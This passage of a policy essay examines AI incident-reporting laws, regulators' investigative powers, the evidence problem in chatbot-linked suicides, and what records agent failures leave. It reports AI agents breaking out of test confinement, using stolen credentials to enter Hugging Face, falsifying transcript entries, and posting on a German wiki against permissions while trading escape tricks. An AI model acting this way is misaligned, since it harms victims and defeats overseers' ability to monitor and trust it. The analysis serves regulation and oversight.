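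A California law that took effect in January bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law addresses one difficulty in applying hacking laws to agents, but probably not the requirement to prove knowledge. According to Lotz, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or through willful blindness. The company's own timeline helps LASST's case because it shows that staff had seen agents getting online without permission in May. OpenAI can answer that nobody at the company knew its agents were inside Hugging Face until July 20.

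LASST may also have to show that it has the right to sue over a break-in at another organization. It argues that OpenAI's practices diverted work and resources to dealing with the incident.

The suit gives other developers a reason to publish less. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's has the legal protection that keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits, and a plaintiff can use a frank account of missed warnings. But if the case goes forward, LASST's lawyers could demand the records of June 27 and question the people who let the test continue.

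## The first laws that require AI developers to report incidents

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face intrusion, but no American law clearly required the company to report it to a government. California already had an incident-reporting law for the most capable AI models, but it mostly concerns deaths, injuries and enormous losses. The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A second California law, on companion chatbots, requires yearly statistics rather than reports of particular incidents.

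### The EU's duty for the most capable models

The AI Act has two reporting duties. One covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". General-purpose models are those usable for many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and systemic risk roughly means that a model could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

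Under Article 55, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the developer of such a model must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists the harms that make an incident serious:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
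- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The model may cause the harm directly or indirectly.

The European Commission's code of practice, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

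A company gets twice as long to report a death as a hack, possibly because it is usually harder to link a death to months of chatbot conversations than to link a break-in to a server log.

The company must then investigate the causes, update the AI Office at least every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also look for incidents by monitoring news stories, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other developers a way to report problems. NHTSA's crash-reporting order has no such requirement, which was one of Consumer Reports' complaints about it.

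The code does not require a company to report a near miss by itself, but a report on a serious incident should cover any related pattern the company has noticed, including data on near misses.

The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Models already on the market when the duty took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is one of these models.

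The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. A voluntary European code cannot stop an American plaintiff from asking a court for the report.

### High-risk systems and an awkward start date

The Act's other duty concerns "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring, grading students or deciding who gets credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the company that provides such a system must normally report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The company has at most 15 days to report, or ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

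The EU delayed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), rules for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose now start on December 2, 2027. Those for products start on August 2, 2028.

Article 73 is not listed among the delayed articles, so the reporting duty formally began on August 2, 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems is delayed, so the duty probably won't apply to any system until December 2027. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

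Self-driving cars mostly fall outside these rules because the Act leaves them to European vehicle law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats machinery, including industrial robots, similarly. Under it, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements, including incident reporting, to machinery law by August 2028. In Europe too, who is told about a robot accident therefore depends partly on where the robot is used.

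Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, but forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. This restriction would help an accident investigator, and none of the American laws discussed here has an equivalent.

### The two California laws and the RAISE Act

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

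The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and a death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

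A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a cyberattack a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The fourth kind of reportable incident is the only one that doesn't require actual harm.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's wording closely. The main differences are a shorter reporting deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

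California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they use.

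| | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | California: SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident linked to a model with systemic risk | Serious incident linked to a high-risk system | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | None; the report is annual |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | Once a year |
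| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office if the provider also made the underlying model | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Publicity | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymized annual summary | Annual report by the office | State posts the data online |
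| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same if the AI Office is in charge; otherwise set by each country | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No state fine; injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | In practice, probably December 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026, with reports from July 2027 |

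For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, a fine of 3 percent of sales would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

### Three events under five duties

The table below applies each duty to three events, assuming that each law is in force and that the event happens where it applies.

| | A user's suicide after chatbot use | The Hugging Face intrusion | An agent deletes a customer's data |
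|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | Yes, if the developer suspects that its model contributed | Yes under the code, unless the exemption for testing applies | Only if the harm is serious |
| EU: high-risk systems | No, for an ordinary chatbot | No | Only if the agent was doing high-risk work |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Probably not | Unclear | Almost certainly not |
| SB 243 | Not the death itself | No | No |

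European law comes closest to requiring a report of a suicide like the one in the Raine case, because it covers deaths that a model causes indirectly. But the developer is the first to judge whether its model contributed. OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case, and a company in its position would be reluctant to tell a regulator that it suspects a link. It may also learn of a death late, perhaps only when the family sues.

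Under SB 53, a lawyer would have to argue that a harmful conversation amounts to "loss of control" of the model. That argument seems weak when the chatbot was answering its user, as its developer intended. SB 243 was written with these deaths in mind, but the statistics it requires could mislead. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each of those counted as a crisis referral, the annual total would include them all but would not record his death.

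The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking, so a developer that had not signed the code of practice could argue that copying four private code repositories was not serious harm to property. The code of practice removes most of this doubt by listing cyberattacks under its five-day deadline. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20, so on this reading it had until July 25 to report.

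Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's clause on deception could apply. The agents' falsified transcript entries might qualify. The exclusion for tests may not help OpenAI, because this test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the company could also reasonably argue that the falsifications were too minor to subvert its monitoring or show a higher risk of catastrophe.

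Suppose an agent erases a small company's order records. European law would require a report if this was "serious harm to property", but it is debatable whether data is property and how much of it must be lost. If the records contained personal information, losing them might also breach data-protection law, which could make the incident reportable under the fundamental rights category. If the data belonged to a power company, the two-day deadline could apply, but only if the disruption was irreversible. If there was a good backup, the incident might not have to be reported at all.

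### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

The European duty has already produced at least one report, or something close to one. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the agents had permission to read the site but not to post. They got around the restriction and left about 18,000 messages. AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reported that they swapped answers to test questions and tricks for escaping their digital confinement.

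The public learned of this on September 4 from outside research and from Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI then acknowledged the incident after weeks of silence. Three days after the story broke, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was looking into it.

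The law may not have required this report. Nobody was hurt, and unwanted messages on a wiki are hardly serious harm to property, though the agents' evasion of the site's defenses might count as a cyberattack. OpenAI may have reported the incident as a precaution, which regulators should want.

The date of the report matters more than its legal basis, but the date does not appear to be public. If OpenAI sent the report in May or June, the AI Office knew before the attack on Hugging Face that the company's agents were coordinating on outside websites. If OpenAI sent it in September, the AI Office found out barely earlier than the public did from newspapers. The incident also shows that the public gains little from a confidential reporting system, even when a company uses it.

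### The AI Office's questions

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins by July 31, two days before its enforcement powers began, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

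Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed in October that the office had sent such requests but did not name the recipients. She said they covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organizations based in the EU.

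Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report on December 6 that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The new powers make it harder for a company to stall. The EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. The Commission can now fine a company just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation, according to Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web. The Commission also has to consider the American reaction. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

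### Does the Act cover tests?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both escaped during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before their release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Some lawyers therefore argue that the AI Office has no authority over the incidents.

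The European Commission's *Recital 115*, however, describes the reporting duty as arising when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI never planned to try its agents on Hugging Face.

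Whether the exemption applies may depend on which model was running. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used OpenAI's internal research model, which looks like what the exemption describes. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. If Sol was already on the European market in July, OpenAI could hardly say it was awaiting release. The code also treats versions of a model with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. The AI Office could therefore have a fairly strong case about Sol, but a weak one about the internal model, which did most of the damage.

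Another approach, suggested by Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The AI Office could then examine the company's precautions, but it would still have to explain why the exemption does not apply to them.

The exemption makes sense for an experiment whose effects stay in the laboratory, but when agents break into somebody else's servers, the victim's losses are the same whether or not the model was for sale. California's law handles this better in one respect, because developers reporting an incident state whether it involved internal use of a model. However, the law would require reports on few incidents of this kind.

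### Who can investigate after a report arrives

When a company is required to report an incident, the authority first receives the company's own account. To check that account, the authority must be able to demand evidence the company has not offered. Of the bodies that receive these reports, the AI Office has the strongest powers.

The AI Office can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and order restrictions on its sale. It has further powers over AI systems such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model. Under the 2026 amendments, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy data, question staff, order the company to preserve records and appoint outside experts. It can also fine a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate.

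These powers would be less useful after another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. An agent in an internal test may not count as a system under the Act, and the right to enter premises applies only in the EU, while OpenAI's main offices are in San Francisco. The AI Office may also have too few staff for such an inquiry. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

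The AI Office resembles NHTSA more than the NTSB because it investigates whether a company has broken the law. For AI systems, it can close a case by making the company's own promises binding. That might fix the problem quickly without a public explanation of what went wrong. National authorities will have comparable powers over many high-risk systems and will also focus on compliance.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports from developers and the public, but the law gives it no power to demand transcripts or inspect a developer. The state's attorney general can investigate a suspected violation and sue. New York's law also relies on the attorney general to bring cases, though the new office it creates can write rules. Under SB 243, California's Office of Suicide Prevention receives statistics to publish, but the law gives it no power to investigate a death.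 Bills in Congress could add a federal investigator, but none has become law.

California does not appear to have published any incident reports, and outsiders can't easily find out whether it has received any because individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and omits the developers' names, so readers may not be able to tell whether three incidents involved three companies or only one.

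## Why physical and conversational harms are investigated differently

Two federal agencies investigated Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo because its robotaxis had passed school buses, although they hit no one. No accident investigator looked into the death of Megan Garcia's son, which she blamed on a Character.AI chatbot when she sued the chatbot's developer and Alphabet's Google. Alphabet had the same lawyers and lobbyists available in both cases, so its political influence can't explain why only the first was investigated.

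Other possible explanations are that older laws happened to cover vehicles, that crashes are visible, and that it is hard to prove what a conversation caused. It may also matter whether there were outside witnesses, whether speech and privacy are protected, and whether a remedy is available. Political influence could still help explain why Congress has not created an investigator for chatbots.

### A system that already existed

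Federal accident investigation began with aircraft. In 1926 Congress assigned the Department of Commerce to investigate the causes of air accidents, according to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. A bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board took over in 1940. When the NTSB opened in 1967, its first 185 employees came from that bureau, according to State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives* (2017). The new board therefore started with four decades of aviation experience, and it also covered roads, railroads, ships and pipelines.

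Federal regulation of cars took longer. Until the 1960s, efforts to make highways safer concentrated on the road and the driver (Weingroff, 2021, *A Moment in Time*). In *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act*, President Johnson (1966) said that more than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads that century. He pointed out that every other form of transportation already had federal safety standards, and complained that nobody knew for certain whether faulty brakes, soft shoulders or drunk drivers caused more accidents.

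According to the University of Delaware, two things had increased the pressure on Congress. The National Safety Council estimated that car accidents had killed 49,000 people in 1965, and that November the consumer activist Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of putting style before safety. The big manufacturers resisted at first, and in *NHTSA's Past and Potential*, Nader (2006) recalls battles with them in both houses of Congress. The industry still became subject to its first mandatory federal safety standards.

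Public discussion of chatbots somewhat resembles the discussion of cars before 1966. In its response to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI emphasized the user's history and conduct. Those may well matter, as a driver's drinking matters after a crash, but they don't show whether the product was also at fault.

The 1966 act covers vehicle safety defects, whether the fault is in a brake or in software. When driverless cars arrived, NHTSA could use a 55-year-old power to demand crash reports, and the NTSB could send its highway investigators to Tempe, without anyone having to persuade Congress that AI was dangerous.

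The historical explanation fits the cases better than any other. It also accounts for inconsistencies in how robots are treated, such as the different rules for crashes of the same Amazon drone. But an old law can still make a sensible distinction, so the historical explanation doesn't show whether the difference is justified.

### Visible events, witnesses and remedies

Investigators can start from the time and place of a crash. A suicide also has a time and place, but the chatbot failure that may have contributed to it can be spread over months of messages. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that some harms are too diffuse or private for individual reports to capture, giving the example of how chatbots respond to people considering self-harm. For such harms, they recommend surveys and data from the companies.

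That is a good reason not to copy NHTSA's crash form for chatbots, but it hardly justifies failing to investigate a death that a family has already linked to a chatbot. The company's records normally show when each message was sent, and investigators can read the exact words, which is more precise evidence than most witnesses to a car crash can offer.

Outside witnesses affect which failures become public. Cameras on Austin's school buses repeatedly recorded violations by Waymo's cars, whereas a conversation with a chatbot usually has one human witness, who may be dead. But witnesses don't determine who investigates. NHTSA opened its Santa Monica investigation after Waymo reported the crash. ChatGPT's users complained publicly in April 2025 that an update had made it too flattering, but no regulator checked whether the update had harmed anyone.

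That case also had a remedy, since OpenAI could restore the earlier model. But no regulator was responsible for ordering the remedy or checking that it worked.

### What one death can prove

A more serious difference is that cause is harder to prove in conversational harms. Nobody doubts that Elaine Herzberg died because an SUV hit her at 39 mph. When a ChatGPT user dies by suicide, the death might have happened anyway. ChatGPT has so many users that a great many of them would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them.

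The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the most recent year in WHO's *Suicide data*. UN News (2025) gives the global rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people. A separate estimate, in *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021*, is 746,000 deaths, or 9.0 per 100,000 after adjusting for age. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If ChatGPT had no effect on them and they died by suicide at the global rate, the expected number would be:

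1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

That is almost 300 a day. About 2,000 people a week would die within roughly a week of using ChatGPT, purely by coincidence.

The calculation assumes that all 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT, that their number stays constant for a year, and that the 2021 rate still applies. It also assumes that users resemble the world's population in age, sex, country and mental health, which is not exactly true, since small children rarely use chatbots and some countries have far more users than others. At the lowest and highest regional rates that UN News lists, 4.0 and 11.5 per 100,000, the total would be 48,000 or 138,000. The data are also imperfect, because WHO has to model the figures for countries with about 61 percent of the world's suicides. The result is rough, but only a very large error would make the number small.

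One user's death therefore proves little about ChatGPT. Even a chat log that mentions suicide is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, because many people who were already in danger will have told ChatGPT about it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is now 1.8 million people a week if that share still holds. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to count and that small changes in method could alter the estimate significantly.

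This arithmetic gives OpenAI little reassurance. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1 percent, about 1,080 more people would die each year, but global statistics would not reveal the increase because the estimate of 746,000 deaths has an uncertainty range of 692,000 to 800,000. A 1 percent fall, perhaps because some people found ChatGPT helpful to talk to late at night, would be just as hard to detect.

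### What population studies could show

Researchers could compare chatbot users with similar people who do not use chatbots, but people who are already unwell may use them more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 articles and found that the causal relationship was often unclear. None was a randomized trial of harm, and such a trial would often be unethical. One study that followed people over time found that poor mental health predicted later problematic use of chatbots, but not the reverse.

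Surveys about chatbot harms rely on what users report. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure is alarming if accurate, but researchers would need the conversations to check what the chatbots wrote.

A more convincing study would use software updates. If a company gives a new version to a randomly chosen group of users first, their earlier mental health should be about the same as everyone else's, so a difference that appears afterward probably comes from the update. However, suicide is so rare that researchers would need about 18 million people in each group for a year. That would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent rise from a rate of 9 per 100,000, by the usual statistical standard. They would also have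 to link accounts to death records. A study of hospital admissions or conversations about suicide could be smaller, but OpenAI would still have to cooperate.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to do without that cooperation. From public figures, they estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them:

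| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of harmful responses rose. A count of incidents would show only the rise. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

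The totals are probably too high. The researchers applied OpenAI's test results to all chatbots, but OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations for those tests and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The improvement may be real, since OpenAI also reported fewer bad responses in actual use, but outsiders cannot check that figure.

### Why individual logs still matter

Even a perfect population study would not show an engineer what to fix. It might show that hospital admissions rose after a new version of ChatGPT was released, but not whether the cause was flattery, the memory feature or a safeguard that failed in long conversations.

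The base rate explains why many people who die will have used ChatGPT, but not why a chatbot would help somebody plan a death or discourage them from asking for help. If an individual log shows a chatbot doing either, investigators can treat the response as a failure and look for its cause without first proving that the user would otherwise have lived. The NTSB is taking a similar approach to Waymo's school bus violations.

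The FDA also collects reports about surgical robots even when the cause is uncertain. For chatbots, the closest substitute is press coverage, which is a poor one. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 with usable information about evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied mainly on police or medical documents.

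*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports collected directly from users and people close to them. Raters found signs of delusional beliefs in 102, and in about half of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. The participants were volunteers, so the figures don't measure how common the problem is, but the reports do suggest what an investigator should look for in a log.

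### Speech, products and Section 230

American law is more cautious about regulating speech than physical products such as car brakes. One dispute is whether chatbot replies are covered by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. A chatbot writes its own replies, but the user's prompt shapes them, so *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes the law as unsettled. The argument for immunity seems weak, because a user who asks a question hasn't written the answer.

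A German court reasoned similarly in May 2026 when it ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The court found that the summaries rewrote existing material into new statements. Its ruling is preliminary and does not bind American courts.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) explains how American judges have narrowed Section 230 in cases about social media. In California, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the law protects a company's decisions about what to publish, but not about how to design a product. A federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok*, holding that an algorithm's recommendations were the platform's own expression and therefore outside Section 230.

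A developer that accepts this reasoning may lose one defense but gain another under the First Amendment, which protects a company's own expression. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that this protection applies to AI-generated content, partly because the Supreme Court has long protected corporations' speech. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* sets out the opposing argument that machine learning is useful because its output is unpredictable, which makes that output unlike a person's own speech.

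*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the free speech rights at stake could belong to the AI, its developer or its users. Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive speech, which does not require a chatbot to have any rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) objects that it is unclear how the words could be speech if they are not the chatbot's. Users still seem to have a real interest in reading them, just as people have a right to read books whose authors are dead.

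Courts must also decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because strict liability requires a product. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) contrasts AI as a product with AI as a speaker. Most courts have looked at particular features instead of classifying the whole chatbot, though at least one has treated a whole chatbot as a product. A chatbot that gives medical advice resembles a doctor, but no equivalent of malpractice law covers it.

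These disputes mostly concern who must pay and what the government may forbid, and they do not decide whether anyone may find out what happened. A safety board with no power to order changes could explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer without censoring the chatbot. Investigators already study words that contribute to safety failures, such as the remote worker's wrong answer to a Waymo in Austin.

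Privacy is a stronger objection, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell their families. But a board could read a dead user's conversations and keep most of them private, as the NTSB already does with cockpit recordings.

The board would still pose some danger to speech, because a developer might treat its recommendations about acceptable answers as orders, particularly if the President could dismiss its members at will. That is a reason to limit the board to safety questions and protect its independence.

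### The influence of developers

Carmakers were powerful in 1966, but they failed to block federal safety regulation after decades of recorded road deaths. Nobody knows how many deaths chatbots have caused or prevented, so developers can oppose new duties without having to explain away a figure like 49,000 deaths a year.

McGregor thinks politics is part of the problem, because governments find it hard to collect data that could make powerful companies liable. He notes that even the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to collect and distribute information about product hazards was hard to win and is still contested.

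Opponents of new reporting duties also raise arguments that deserve an answer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that broad requirements could burden developers, produce information of little value and expose companies to lawsuits, according to *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*. Influence is a plausible reason for Congress's inaction, but the cases do not show how much it matters.

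### Is the difference justified?

The best argument for treating chatbots differently starts with consent: a chatbot's users choose to start a conversation and can usually stop, whereas Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's experiment. People can also judge a chatbot's words before acting on them, which they cannot do with the force of a car. Investigators would often be unable to tell whether those words changed anything, and they would have to read intimate conversations to try. They would also see the people who died after using a chatbot but not those it helped. Their recommendations might push developers to make chatbots end difficult conversations quickly, which could leave some users with nobody to talk to.

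The strongest argument that the difference is a historical accident is that nobody weighed the reasons for treating chatbots differently and decided against an investigator. Congress wrote the vehicle laws half a century before driverless taxis, and agencies applied them to software because the software was in a car. Many of the supposed reasons for not investigating chatbots have not stopped agencies elsewhere. The FDA collects reports when the cause is uncertain, and the NTSB handles private recordings. Voluntary use also explains the difference poorly, since Waymo's passengers choose to ride and some chatbot users are children or severely ill.

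The second case is more convincing about the lack of any investigator, but the first shows that copying the vehicle system would be a mistake. NHTSA can learn a lot from a form about a crash, but a count of suicides among chatbot users would mislead almost everyone who read it. A sensible inquiry would combine company-wide data with a few detailed investigations of logs, without having to decide whether the chatbot caused each death.

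### Why the explanations fail for AI agents

Most of the reasons for treating chatbots differently do not apply to agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, the two companies could identify the servers, the stolen credentials and the files. If an agent deletes a customer's database, there is normally a record of when it happened and an obvious victim.

Investigators can establish what such an agent did by matching its commands against the victim's own records, so they do not need a base rate for break-ins by other hackers. In the Hugging Face case, they also do not need to ask whether the company would have given its private code to OpenAI's agents without the break-in.

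Hugging Face was also an outside witness, and OpenAI had remedies available, such as stopping the tests.

The free-speech argument is especially weak for AI agents. Using a stolen password is not protected expression, even when a language model does it through text commands. An agent's records may contain customers' private information, but security firms handle that problem whenever they investigate a break-in.

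The remaining explanations are the absence of an older law covering chatbots and AI agents, and whatever influence developers have over new laws. The lack of physical injury does not seem to explain the difference, because the school bus cases were investigated even though nobody was hurt.

Some agent failures will still be hard to explain. Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the old files" and it erases records the company needed. The user may have given a careless instruction, the company may have given the agent too much access, or the developer may have trained it to guess when it should have asked. All three may have contributed, much as Uber's operator, managers and software did in the Tempe crash. An investigator would need to know what the agent was told, what information it could access and what it did.

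## What evidence an AI agent's failure leaves

Investigators can work out why an AI agent failed only if somebody kept records. Governments have partly specified in advance what those records must contain for cars, but what is available for AI agents depends mostly on company policy and how soon somebody notices the failure.

### What a car's recorder keeps

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as the car's speed and whether the driver was braking. American rules don't require carmakers to install one, but they set a common format for those that do. The current format covers the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. Carmakers asked the agency to reconsider, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the change.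 It will now apply to a quarter of vehicles built from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*.

After an airbag deploys, the recorder must lock its data so that a later event cannot overwrite it. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Anyone else generally needs that person's consent or a court's permission to access it, with exceptions for NHTSA and NTSB investigations.

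The European Union has required recorders in all new cars and vans since July 2024. Drivers cannot switch them off, and the stored data must not identify the vehicle or its owner. National authorities may use the data only to research and analyze accidents.

Many countries, though not the United States, apply common vehicle regulations drawn up at the United Nations. Two of these regulations cover crash recorders, and a third covers a separate data store for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks them. This store records events such as the system switching on or asking the driver to take over. In June 2026 the UN adopted broader rules for automated driving systems, which also require vehicles to store safety data and make them available for oversight, UN News reported. One proposal during the drafting would have required camera images from seven seconds before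 the triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A standard crash recorder could have shown the NTSB how fast the Volvo in Tempe was going, but the board needed Uber's own logs to learn that the software kept changing how it classified Elaine Herzberg. Investigators of AI agents face the same difficulty, because records of what an agent did are usually easier to find than records of why it did it.

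### A black box for robots

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a fuller recorder for robots, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a device that would store all relevant data, including the internal states of the component that weighs the ethics of a robot's actions. An investigator could then discover exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision.

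In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. It describes a device or piece of software that securely records a robot's sensor readings, control decisions and movements, for use after accidents and near misses. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tried the approach on an accident, acted out by volunteers, involving a robotic frame worn on the upper body. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and considered their accounts alongside the recorded data.

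Discovering "exactly why" an accident happened is most realistic for a robot that follows explicit rules, because its log can show which rule it applied. A language model's internal state is a huge set of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. But the staged accident's method of combining the machine's records with witnesses' accounts would work for agents too.

### What an agent investigation needs

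*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that safety engineers use to trace the chain of causes behind an accident. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, for example by training it on flawed feedback. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague request or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in carrying out the task, such as overlooking a warning. The term "cognitive" does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

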